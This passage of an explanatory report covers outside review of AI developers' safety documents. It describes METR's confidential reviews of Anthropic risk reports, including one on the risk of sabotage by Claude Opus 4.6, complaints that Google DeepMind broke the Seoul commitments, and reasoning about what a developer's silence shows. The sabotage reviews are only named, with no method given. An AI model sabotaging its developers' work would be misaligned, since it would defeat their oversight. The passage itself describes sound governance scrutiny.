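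Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic check METR's review for secrets before publication. Anthropic asked for no changes. METR also found Anthropic's redactions, which covered details of training methods, data filtering and internal research, to be reasonable. Only two redactions concerned information that mattered to METR's conclusions, and at METR's suggestion Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had removed. Readers who can't see the redacted text therefore at least have an outside reviewer's assurance that it doesn't hide a flaw in the argument.

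### Later risk reports

In 2026, Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted report, this time on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version dated 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

The next review was more critical of Anthropic. The company's February 2026 risk report covered several kinds of catastrophic risk, with one appendix entirely blacked out. METR examined the section on models that automate research and development, using unpublished material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support its claim that the risk is very low. This criticism concerned the report's argument,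 and METR did not find that the risk was high. On 8 May, METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

METR reads Anthropic's documents only because Anthropic lets it, yet it publicly rejected one of the company's central arguments, and Anthropic continued to give it access to internal material later in the year. This is some evidence that a reviewer who depends on a company's goodwill won't always be lenient. But it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry because it involves only one company and one reviewer, and a government body might have more to lose than METR.

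It is harder to establish who reads the most recent reports. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it would show the redacted text to "some external reviewers" and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate, but it did not name them in that passage. The institute tested Mythos Preview in the same period and could have been one of the reviewers, though no public source confirms this.

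The August 2026 report may have had no formal outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, can request one. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so, and thought it should at least do so next time. The August report described the situation as of 15 July, about a month earlier, which thezvi considered a long time at the current pace of development.

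The institute does not appear as a reviewer in any of these published reviews. Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that the institute, CAISI and METR have tested and evaluated its models. METR has also read risk reports, which goes beyond the testing described there.

### Complaints about broken undertakings

The most prominent complaint from British politicians after 2024 was an open letter in which 60 MPs and peers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, as TIME reported in August 2025. The company had not published details of its safety tests when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March. It replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the institute.

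Both sides could cite the Seoul commitments. They ask for public transparency, which the MPs and peers found lacking, but they set no deadline for publishing a model's test results and allow a company to share sensitive details only with trusted actors. In its reply, Google referred to outside testing but did not say whether the testers had read its argument for releasing the model.

Some companies have not kept a simpler promise, to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, when twenty had signed the Seoul commitments. The original sixteen had promised to publish theirs before the Paris summit ten months earlier. A company without a framework has not said which dangers it looks for, so it is unlikely to have a safety case to share.

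In the dispute over Mythos 5.1, it is less clear that Anthropic broke a promise. Anthropic had regularly given the institute early access, but that did not commit it to sharing every model. The Seoul commitments call for sharing only "as appropriate", and an American developer could reasonably think that a White House request affected what was appropriate.

### Why silence proves little

A developer that shared a safety case in confidence might never mention it, and the institute would be bound not to. An outsider should therefore expect to find no public record, whether or not any safety cases were shared.

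A developer's silence is stronger evidence that it has not given the institute a safety case if it would be likely to announce having done so. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that a developer has shared one at 50 per cent. If a developer that had shared a safety case would say so publicly only one time in five, its silence should lower the estimate to about 44 per cent. If it would say so four times in five, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent.

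The second figure may be more accurate for Anthropic and OpenAI up to September 2025. Both wanted credit for their openness and published detailed lists of what they had shared, including classifier scores, so they would probably have listed a full safety case, perhaps under another name. Neither has published such a detailed list since. Google DeepMind, the only one of the three companies whose framework uses the term "safety case", has never published a comparable list.

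The institute's own publications are also an incomplete record of the models it tests. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that the institute's scientists were evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, but no title in its list of posts, which goes back to February 2024, names a Gemini model.
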